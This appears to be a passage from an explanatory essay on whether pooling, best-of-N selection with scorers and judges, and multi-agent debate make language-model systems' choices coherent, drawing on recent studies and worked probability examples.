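| Grok, pooled | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty |

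All four models put physical care first and loyalty last, as the human ratings do. The apparent hierarchy of principles may therefore partly reflect differences in the scenarios' severity, which Wasson and colleagues acknowledge could affect the rankings. Averaging the published probabilities over the two orders within each block would separate the effect of order from the effect of content.

Whether the pooled ranking is an artefact also depends on what someone wants to know. It is poor evidence that the model weighs moral principles in a fixed order. But a system that always averaged the model's answers to the same 12 prompts and followed the result would make choices without cycles, whatever produced the averages. In a particular case, though, its choice could differ from the answer the model gives whichever option comes first.

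### Consistent framings that pool into a cycle

Pooling can also destroy a ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of choice probabilities, which could come from two framings of the same question.

| | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | A B C |
| Framing 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | B C A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

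Each framing satisfies the weak condition, but the average favours A over B, B over C and C over A. As with two noisy orderings within one model, when the two framings disagree on a pair, the average follows the one with the stronger preference.

The pooled ranking depends on each framing's share of the samples. If the first framing supplies less than 43%, the ranking is B C A. If it supplies more than 56%, the ranking is A B C. Between those shares, the votes form a cycle. Three wordings that each produce a different one of Condorcet's rankings also form a cycle when weighted equally.

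If all the framings give the same ranking, pooling them can't produce a cycle, whatever their weights, as with a pool of different models. A developer can therefore test each framing separately and look for pairs of options where the majority changes from one framing to another. In the example, the framings disagree about A and B and about A and C, so a developer would have to decide which framing fits the purpose of the system.

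## Does best-of-N selection make a system as coherent as its scorer?

Best-of-N selection keeps one sample instead of combining them all, as voting and averaging do. The model, here called the generator, answers the prompt N times, a scorer rates each answer, and the system returns the highest-rated one, breaking ties at random.

If the scorer is consistent, the system's choices among the N sampled answers are coherent, even when the generator is erratic. But the system can only choose from the answers the generator produces, and it inherits the scorer's faults.

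### What a fixed score guarantees

Suppose the scorer gives each answer a fixed number, regardless of the other candidates. Like the average scores described earlier, these numbers have one consistent order, so the system's choices among the candidates are menu-independent and contain no cycles. This is true however often the generator produces each answer, and even if the generator's own choices between them form a cycle.

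Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out, any rescaling that keeps the order leaves every selection unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true value, which makes every score wrong but still selects the best sample every time.

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, because a scorer usually reads the prompt along with the answer. If one prompt offers suppliers A and B and another offers B and C, the scorer may rate B differently in each, so choices across several prompts can form a cycle. A developer can prevent this by giving the scorer a task description that doesn't list the options.

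A scorer also rates a text, not the option it recommends, so a well-argued case for B may outscore a clumsy case for A. The three dice described earlier show the effect if each roll is the score of one text. With one text per option, the majority choices form a cycle. With many texts per option, the highest scores are almost certain to be 9, 8 and 7, so the cycle disappears and the system ranks A above B above C. That ranking depends on each option's best text, even though all three options have the same average score.

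### What the generator still decides

Suppose the best kind of answer comes up with probability 0.1 on each draw. The chance that 16 draws include it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. If the system runs twice, the chance that only one run finds it is about 30%. The two runs then return different answers, although the scorer ranks the answers the same way both times.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give a rule for the number of draws. If a draw is a good answer with probability at least γ, then the probability that (1/γ) ln(1/ε) draws include no good answer is at most ε. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 30 draws.

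On hard problems, a lack of good candidates can matter far more than poor selection. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, drew 16 answers from GPT-5.2 to each of 93 problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics competition. On 57% of the problems, none of the 16 answers was right. On only 1.1%, their method picked a wrong answer when a right one was available.

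Even if the scorer is perfectly consistent, the system's choices can form a cycle when the generator leaves out candidates. Suppose the scorer ranks supplier A above B above C, and the system draws eight samples per prompt. When the prompt offers A and B, or B and C, the generator recommends each about half the time, so the samples nearly always include both and the system picks the one the scorer ranks higher. When the prompt offers A and C, the generator recommends C 95% of the time, so in 66% of runs all eight samples recommend C and the system returns C. The system therefore usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

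With 14 draws, A appears in just over half of the runs and the majority cycle disappears. If the generator recommended C 99% of the time, this would take 69 draws. When the options are a short, known list, a developer can avoid the problem by scoring every option instead of only those the generator suggests.

### A wrong score, optimised harder

A scorer can be consistent but wrong, and drawing more candidates can then make the system worse. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are plainly wrong and score 3, 29% are right and score 7, and 1% are wrong but persuasive and score 9. With N candidates, the system returns a right answer if at least one candidate is right and none is persuasive but wrong, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.70^N.

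| Draws | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

The average score of the returned answer rises all the way down the table. The system also becomes more consistent, returning the persuasive wrong answer 92% of the time with 256 draws, so a test of coherence would not detect the problem.

Researchers call this *reward over-optimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known early measurements in 2022, and *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits them with quantifying the effect for best-of-N as N grows. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, which let them track true quality while they optimised an imperfect score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), true quality first rose in proportion to √K and then declined. K is the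 KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of ordinary samples. For best-of-N without ties,

$$K = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Best-of-N moves the output distribution away from the base model's slowly as N grows. The KL divergence between the two is at most about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. The benefits also grow slowly. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general rate as close to √(2 ln N) for large N.

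Later work shows that true quality need not decline as N grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then improve. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains the pattern for questions with a right answer. The winning score tends to rise with N, so the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers get the highest scores. When both groups' scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can eventually win because their scores vary more, even if they score lower on average.

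This also happens on standard tests. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports that on two sets of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge questions, when N was large, increasing it further raised the score while accuracy fell.

One remedy is to stop drawing samples early enough. *Whether or Where?* shows that a single pool of scored answers of known quality is enough to estimate how best-of-N would perform at every N up to the pool's size. *Tail Competition* proposes a warning sign based only on the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* studies another remedy, pessimism, which marks down candidates whose scores are uncertain.

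### Lucky candidates and tied ones

Random errors in the scores also lead to worse choices and make the chosen answers look better than they are. Suppose the quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error of the same size to each. The best of 16 scores is then about 2.5 above the mean on average, but the quality of that answer is only 1.25 above it, so half of its apparent lead comes from scoring error. A scorer without errors would have picked an answer 1.77 above the mean on average.

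If the system scores the same 16 answers again, the scoring errors change and another answer may win. Saving the first scores makes the choice repeatable, but only by preserving the errors that helped the first winner.

A developer can easily miss a weak scorer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 user requests from 0 to 100. Across all responses, the ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many developers would accept. Among responses to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27. Picking the highest-rated response gave 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given.

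The overall figure is misleading because most of the variation (81% for the reference scores and 74% for the judge's) is between requests. The judge gets credit for recognising requests that every model answers poorly, but that doesn't help it choose among the responses to one request.

Ties were the other problem. The ranking contained no cycles, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same request had equal ones. The system broke ties at random, so it could return a different answer from the same candidates on the next run.

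The pattern held for five other judges on a smaller set of requests. GPT-5.2 was the best of them, with an overall correlation of 0.87, a correlation of 0.70 within requests and 69% of the possible improvement. Recalibrating the five judges' scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the quality of selection, as expected, since selection uses only the order.

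Most of these responses came from different models or different instructions. A pilot with four draws from a single model was closer to ordinary best-of-N. Its overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot had only 24 requests, so the 2.2% figure is very uncertain.

### One at a time, all at once or in pairs

A language model can rate candidates one at a time (pointwise), compare them in pairs (pairwise), or see the whole set and pick the best (listwise).

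| Method | Calls for 8 candidates | Can choices form a cycle? | Can removing a loser change the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, with fixed scores | 8 | No | No |
| Listwise | 1 | Yes, across different lists | Yes |
| Pairwise, every pair | 28 | Yes | Yes |

Pointwise scoring is the only one of the three that guarantees coherence, but it isn't always the most accurate. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in an agent that types commands into a computer. Before each step, a model with 9 billion parameters proposed eight commands and a verifier picked one to run. Best-of-N suits this setting because a bad command can't always be undone.

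Without selection, the agent completed 50.0% of its runs. When the same model also acted as verifier, listwise choice reached 51.0%, pointwise scoring did slightly better and pairwise judging reached 54.8%. The percentages imply 98 tasks with three runs each, so pairwise judging beat listwise choice by 11 runs out of 294, which could be chance. The verifier mattered much more than the format. The same generator completed 68.0% of its runs when GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the list. Under listwise choice, going from four to eight candidates added 1.7 points with the weaker verifier and 3.4 with the stronger one.

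Landesberg found that asking GPT-5 which of two responses was better, instead of having it rate each separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But pairwise judging did worse than separate ratings when choosing among four responses. On 40 requests, GPT-5 achieved 69% by comparing all six pairs and 80% with separate ratings. On 100 requests, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% with pairwise judging and 26% with separate ratings. The four-response samples are small, but they show that a judge's success on isolated pairs doesn't guarantee better selection from a larger set.

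*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of research agents, measured a similar gap. The researchers took records and reports from agents that search for information, planted one error in a copy of each, and checked whether judges scored the original higher. The best judges scored it higher for 45.7% of errors in reasoning, 54.5% of errors in using tools and 47.5% of errors in final reports. Equal scores counted as failures, so rates near 50% don't mean that the judges were guessing.

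Accuracy fell when the judges had to pick the original from a set that also held four to seven flawed copies. The drop was largest for records of the agents' work and smaller for final reports. Part of the drop is automatic, because the original must outscore every copy. A judge that gets 90% of pairs right would pick the original over five flawed copies only 59% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Accuracy on pairs overstates how well a judge will do in best-of-N, and the gap widens with N.

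### Tournaments between answers

Comparing every pair of eight candidates would take 28 matches, so Guan and Du used a knockout tournament, which takes seven. In each match, five verifiers compare the two answers on different aspects, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, and the answer with more votes advances. Each verifier sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, the system assigns its vote at random.

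The method scored best in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and task. On 150 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-5.2 reached 82.7% with it, compared with 66.0% for a vote among the eight answers and 68.0% for selection by a reward model. Replacing the five aspects with five samples of a general question about which solution was better lowered accuracy to 69.3%, so asking about different aspects helped much more than repeating one question.

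Guan and Du checked every set of three candidates to see how close the verifiers came to consistent rankings. Depending on the verifier, 89% to 98% of these triples were transitive, compared with the 75% expected if coin flips decided every comparison. Eight candidates form 56 triples, so these rates imply an average of about one to six violations per pool. Some violations may involve "no preference" verdicts instead of full cycles.

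These figures describe single verifiers, but a vote among all five decides each match. As with votes among samples, the result can be more or less consistent than the individual verifiers, and the published figures don't show which.

The vote was fairly accurate, picking the right answer over a wrong one 78.4% to 92.3% of the time. To measure how much accuracy the knockout lost, Guan and Du also ran all 28 comparisons on each of 300 chess problems and picked the answer with the most wins, which is Copeland's rule.

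| Selection from eight GPT-5.2 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer without selection | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 70.0% |
| Copeland's rule | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | 80.0% |

They conclude that the knockout captures most of the information in the comparisons. By these figures, it gained 56% of the possible improvement over a single answer, while Copeland's rule gained 81% with four times as many matches.

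Because a knockout's winner can depend on the match order, Guan and Du redrew the brackets five times. GPT-5.2's accuracy on AIME stayed between 80.7% and 84.0%. This stable accuracy doesn't show that the system returns the same answer each time, because a new bracket can turn some right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right. On an open-ended question, the system could return a different acceptable answer for every bracket.

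### When cycles among candidates do no harm

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a tournament can succeed even if its comparisons contain cycles. In their setting, every answer is either good or bad, and the system is not given a reliable scorer. It learns from labelled examples to compare two answers, then compares every pair of candidates and returns one with the most wins.

Suppose comparisons always favor a good answer over a bad one but can go either way between two good or two bad answers. In a pool with B bad answers, each good answer has at least B wins, while each bad answer has at most B − 1 because it can beat only other bad ones. The answer with the most wins is therefore good. For example, if a pool has five bad answers and three good ones that beat each other in a cycle, each good answer has six wins and each bad one has at most four.

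The cycle is harmless here only because the three good answers are equally acceptable. If the answers recommend three different suppliers, the system has no consistent basis for choosing one, and its choice may change from run to run.

The proof requires good answers to win every match against bad ones, which becomes less likely with more candidates. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake among the 28 comparisons of eight answers could be as high as 28%. But winning every match is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. On the chess problems, the verifiers' vote picked the wrong answer in 12% of matches between a right and a wrong answer, yet Copeland's rule still found a right answer in about 95% of the pools that had one.

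The theory also gives a reason to use comparisons even though they can cycle: they can require less knowledge than scores. Suppose one of two answers is always good, and the other is good for some prompts and bad for others in no predictable pattern. Training can't reveal whether the second answer is good for a new prompt, so a system that learns to label each answer separately may wrongly accept it. A system that compares the two needs to know only that the first is never worse. Hanneke and colleagues prove this advantage over good-or-bad labels, but leave open whether learned scores with more than two levels could do as well.

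### Has coherence been gained or only moved?

A scorer that is a fixed function rating one answer at a time gives the system a ranking that the generator's samples lacked. If the scorer is instead a language model that compares answers, the inconsistency mostly moves from the generator to the judge. The judge's verdicts are also samples, which can depend on order and wording and form cycles, so the system again needs a rule for combining them.

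Best-of-N selection doesn't make the generator more coherent, and the ranking comes from the scorer. Guan and Du showed that a developer can easily change that ranking. They added a verifier that favours concise solutions, gave it three votes and reran the tournaments on the same candidates. The selected AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and the number of mathematics problems solved correctly fell by at most three in any setting.

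A developer whose best-of-N system gives inconsistent answers can find the source by saving a pool of candidates and running the selection on it several times. If the answer changes, the cause is noise in the scorer, random tie-breaking or the order of comparisons. If the answer changes only when the generator draws a new pool, the scorer is consistent, and the system needs to draw more candidates or give the scorer every option directly.

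## Does debate among models make the group's choice more coherent?

Voting, averaging and best-of-N combine samples that a system draws separately, whereas in multi-agent debate the samples influence one another first. Each agent, usually a copy of the same model, starts by answering the question alone. In every later round, the agents read answers from the round before, often with the reasoning behind them, and answer again. The system settles on a final answer by taking a vote, continuing the rounds until enough agents agree, or having a judge choose.

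Most experiments on debate measure accuracy on questions with a known answer. They provide little direct evidence about cycles or menu effects, but they show how agents respond to one another, and the coherence of the group's choices depends on those responses.

### Why plain debate may not help

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model an agent as a set of tallies, one per possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching tally for every answer it read, including its own.

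Suppose five agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers are right, which raises the tallies to 6 and 4, and the probability is still 0.6. In a lucky round with five right answers it rises to 0.8, and in a round with none it falls to 0.3. Choi and colleagues prove that these movements always balance:

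$$E[\,p_t \mid \text{tallies after round } t-1\,] = p_{t-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is an agent's probability of answering correctly after round t. Such a process is called a *martingale*. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

The theorem assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as with identical agents who all read one another. It also assumes that every answer adds the same amount, so a careful proof counts no more than a guess. If agents could reliably recognise sound arguments, the theorem would not apply.

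The theorem covers each agent's accuracy, but the accuracy of the vote can still fall. In the example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time on the first answers and 66.7% of the time after one round of debate. By then all five agents have read the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

In experiments with five agents on seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a plain vote on the first answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate beat voting on some sets, such as medical questions. On arithmetic, Qwen's team scored 67% after five rounds of debate, compared with 81% for one agent and 99% for a plain vote. The agents probably got worse as they debated in that test, which a martingale model of debate wouldn't predict.

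### Diversity and confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, look for ways to avoid this result. One is to draw ten answers and open the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one opening answer was right from 79% to 91%. The debate is still a martingale, but it may have a better starting point.

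The proof that choosing a varied team helps assumes that debate succeeds at least as often when more distinct answers are present, which is doubtful on easy questions. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are different mistakes, three of the varied team's five answers are right, or 60%, while a random team would average 80%. The varied team does better if only one of the ten is right and the rest share one mistake, with 20% right answers against an average of 10% for a random team. With this method, both tested models scored about two points below a plain vote on the full MMLU benchmark, although they usually gained on other sets. The method also used twice as many samples as the vote.

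The other change is that each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and confident answers get more influence. In the earlier example, three of the five agents are right and two are wrong. If each right answer adds 1.5 to its tally and each wrong one adds 0.5, an agent's probability of being right rises from 0.6 to 0.71. If the wrong answers are the confident ones and the weights are swapped, it falls to 0.47. Zhu and colleagues prove that accuracy rises on average if confidence correlates with correctness, so they trained the models to state calibrated confidence and to use it.

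With both changes, the two models beat a plain vote on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The vote probably used the untrained models, so training alone may account for part of the gain. However, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group Perspective Matters* that models are often confident in wrong reasoning, so filtering by confidence can spread mistakes. Their system instead learns which peers each agent should read.

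### Voting, consensus and judges

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, kept the debate fixed and varied how it ended. Three Llama 3 8B agents, each with a different expert persona, discussed each question for up to five rounds. Consensus rules ended the discussion when more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed. Voting rules let the agents pick among the proposed answers after three rounds.

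| Task | Voting (average) | Consensus (average) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. The evidence for voting comes from two of the three reasoning tasks, and consensus's advantage on MMLU and GPQA is within the variation between runs. Consensus discussions ended after 1.42 rounds on average, compared with 3.38 for voting, so the two groups differed in discussion length as well as decision method.

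The voting average leaves out approval voting, in which an agent can vote for any number of answers. This rule produced no decision in 59% of cases, often because the agents voted for every answer. When agents approve answers this readily, quick consensus is weak evidence that they have examined the answer.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis that appeared online in 2026, also tests a judge protocol, in which one agent picks the final answer. Judges and voting did better on logic-based tasks, and consensus did better on knowledge tasks. Longer discussions lowered performance, and having the agents write their first solutions independently raised it.

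### Conformity or second thoughts?

An agent that changes its answer during a debate may have learned something from the others, conformed to their answers, or just answered differently when asked again. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares debate with two controls to separate these explanations. In the *self-correction* control, each agent revises its own answer without seeing anyone else's. In the noise control, each agent reads other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. Teams of ten agents answered over three rounds and then voted. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

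| Method | GSM-Hard (1,017 arithmetic problems) | MMLU-Hard (100 science and logic questions) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 25.6% | 57.3% |
| Debate | 58.8% | 60.7% |
| Unrelated reasoning | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| Self-correction | 61.0% | 66.7% |

Debate did well compared with a single answer, but both controls did better. On MMLU-Hard it also used 2.8 times as many tokens as self-correction. Debate was never significantly better than self-correction with any of the three models in the study. Its worst result was with Ministral 3 8B on GSM-Hard, where debating agents abandoned correct answers 70% of the time and the team scored 20.7%, compared with 48.3% for self-correction.

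Debate increased agreement. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of Qwen's agents ended on the most common answer, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the exchange as constructive for individual agents, because agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned only 12.9% of right ones. But if about 60% of answers were right at the start, corrections added 7.6 points of accuracy and abandoned right answers removed 7.7, so accuracy barely changed, much as the martingale predicts.

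*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly why agents change their answers. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions. With no information about the others, 37% of answers changed. Of the answers that didn't change, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer when the agent saw what the others had chosen. These switches met the paper's strict definition of conformity, but they made up only 39.4% of all changes after agents saw the others' choices.

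The majority vote was 76.2% accurate on the agents' first answers and 77.35% accurate after each agent reconsidered alone. Accuracy was also 77.35% when the agents read each other's full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' reasoning corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

Hao and colleagues also built groups of four peers with known answers. Accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If agents only added up answers, accuracy would rise in roughly even steps. The jump from one to two suggests that agents follow the bigger group more than in proportion to its size. Debate then amplifies whatever the first answers favoured, which a vote does with less computation.

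Agents may change their answers less often on questions of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 political and social questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the members reported, yet the members' final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. These figures aren't limited to questions where the members disagreed, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Hao and colleagues.

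Results also vary with the set-up. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), each room had six agents, three on each side of a policy question. In some rooms, no agent changed position. In the others, 47% of agents had changed sides by the third round.

### A unanimous cycle

A group can agree on each question and still give inconsistent answers across several. Suppose three agents hold Condorcet's rankings, A B C, B C A and C A B, and the system runs a separate debate on each pair. Two agents prefer A to B, and the third gives in. The same happens for B over C and for C over A. Each agent has given in once, and the group now unanimously supports a cycle that none of its members held at the start.

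This also defeats the safeguard of acting only on unanimous preferences, which works only if every sample is consistent. After these debates, the agents' answers are no longer consistent, so the rule allows the cycle.

Agents that only count answers would not remove the cycle either. Choi and colleagues extend their theorem to the average belief of a group whose members differ. If average support is two thirds on each of the three pairs, debate leaves it at two thirds in expectation, but a ranking would require support on at least one pair to fall below one half.

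A system could instead have the agents debate complete rankings. If they all settle on one ranking, the cycle is gone. But the three rankings start with equal support, so the winner may depend on which agent speaks first or sounds most certain, and another run could end with a different ranking. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents lean toward the most confident peer, in a system that listed that peer's answer first.

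### The deliberation hypothesis

Political theorists are more hopeful about discussion. People who talk an issue through may still disagree about what to do but come to agree on what the disagreement is about. If they all place the options along the same line, from low to high taxes for example, their preferences become single-peaked and majority votes can't form a cycle. Theorists call this agreement on the dimension a *meta-agreement*.

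Discussion could also help three agents choose a supplier when their rankings form a cycle because one judges by price, another by reliability and the third by speed. Suppose it persuades them to place the suppliers on a line from cheap to reliable. They can still prefer different points on that line, but their rankings no longer form a cycle, although they also no longer take speed into account.

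List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested the hypothesis with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it. Preferences were closer to single-peaked afterwards. An earlier version of the paper reports that this shift was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Growing agreement on the answer did not fully explain the shift.

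Simulations suggest limits to how far debate can make a group's choice more coherent. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) reports that rational deliberation tends to bring preferences closer to being *single-plateaued*, where several neighbouring options can tie for first place. It argues that the explanation by meta-agreement doesn't carry over to that case. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), simulated voters adjusted their rankings toward the majority among voters with similar views. This reduced cycles only when the range of influence was neither too narrow nor too wide. When it was too wide, consistent results were rare and occurred because nearly everyone voted the same way.

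Language models may be closer to this last case than to the citizens. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports 120 policy debates in which agents with different assigned values tended to converge on the same option. In a child welfare scenario, giving each set of values to a different model cut the concentration of first choices from 70.9% to 46.1%. Such convergence would reduce cycles, but only by discarding the values the agents were supposed to represent.

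### An experiment that would test it

A search of preprints found no study that counts cycles in the choices of debating language models. The search did not cover menu effects. Existing experiments provide most of what such a study would need.

Researchers would need sets of three options that the agents rank differently, such as suppliers that are strong on different criteria. For each set, five agents would privately rank the options and choose between each pair. Some teams would then debate each pair in a separate conversation, and others would debate the complete ranking. After each round, the agents would answer the same private questions again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* keeps such answers out of the conversation so that measuring a position doesn't influence the debate.

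That study also has two controls. In one, agents answer the survey again without discussion, and in the other, each agent speaks over several rounds but sees only its own earlier turns. The controls matter most if the researchers select sets whose first votes form a cycle, because some of those cycles arise by chance and would disappear in a second vote without any debate. If the agents are indifferent, for example, three out of four cycles would disappear.

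The main measure would be the share of sets whose majority votes form a cycle. That share is 9% when many voters rank at random. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall from 9% to 4.5% would take about 480 sets in each condition. With five agents, three pairs and three rounds, the condition with separate debates would need about 21,600 answers, plus the private ones.

The private rankings would show why any fall occurred. If the deliberation hypothesis holds for these agents, they will still rank the options differently, but more of their rankings will fit on one line. If they have conformed, most will give the same ranking. Repeating each debate would then test whether the group reaches that ranking again, and repeating it without the lowest-ranked option would test whether the winner stays the same.
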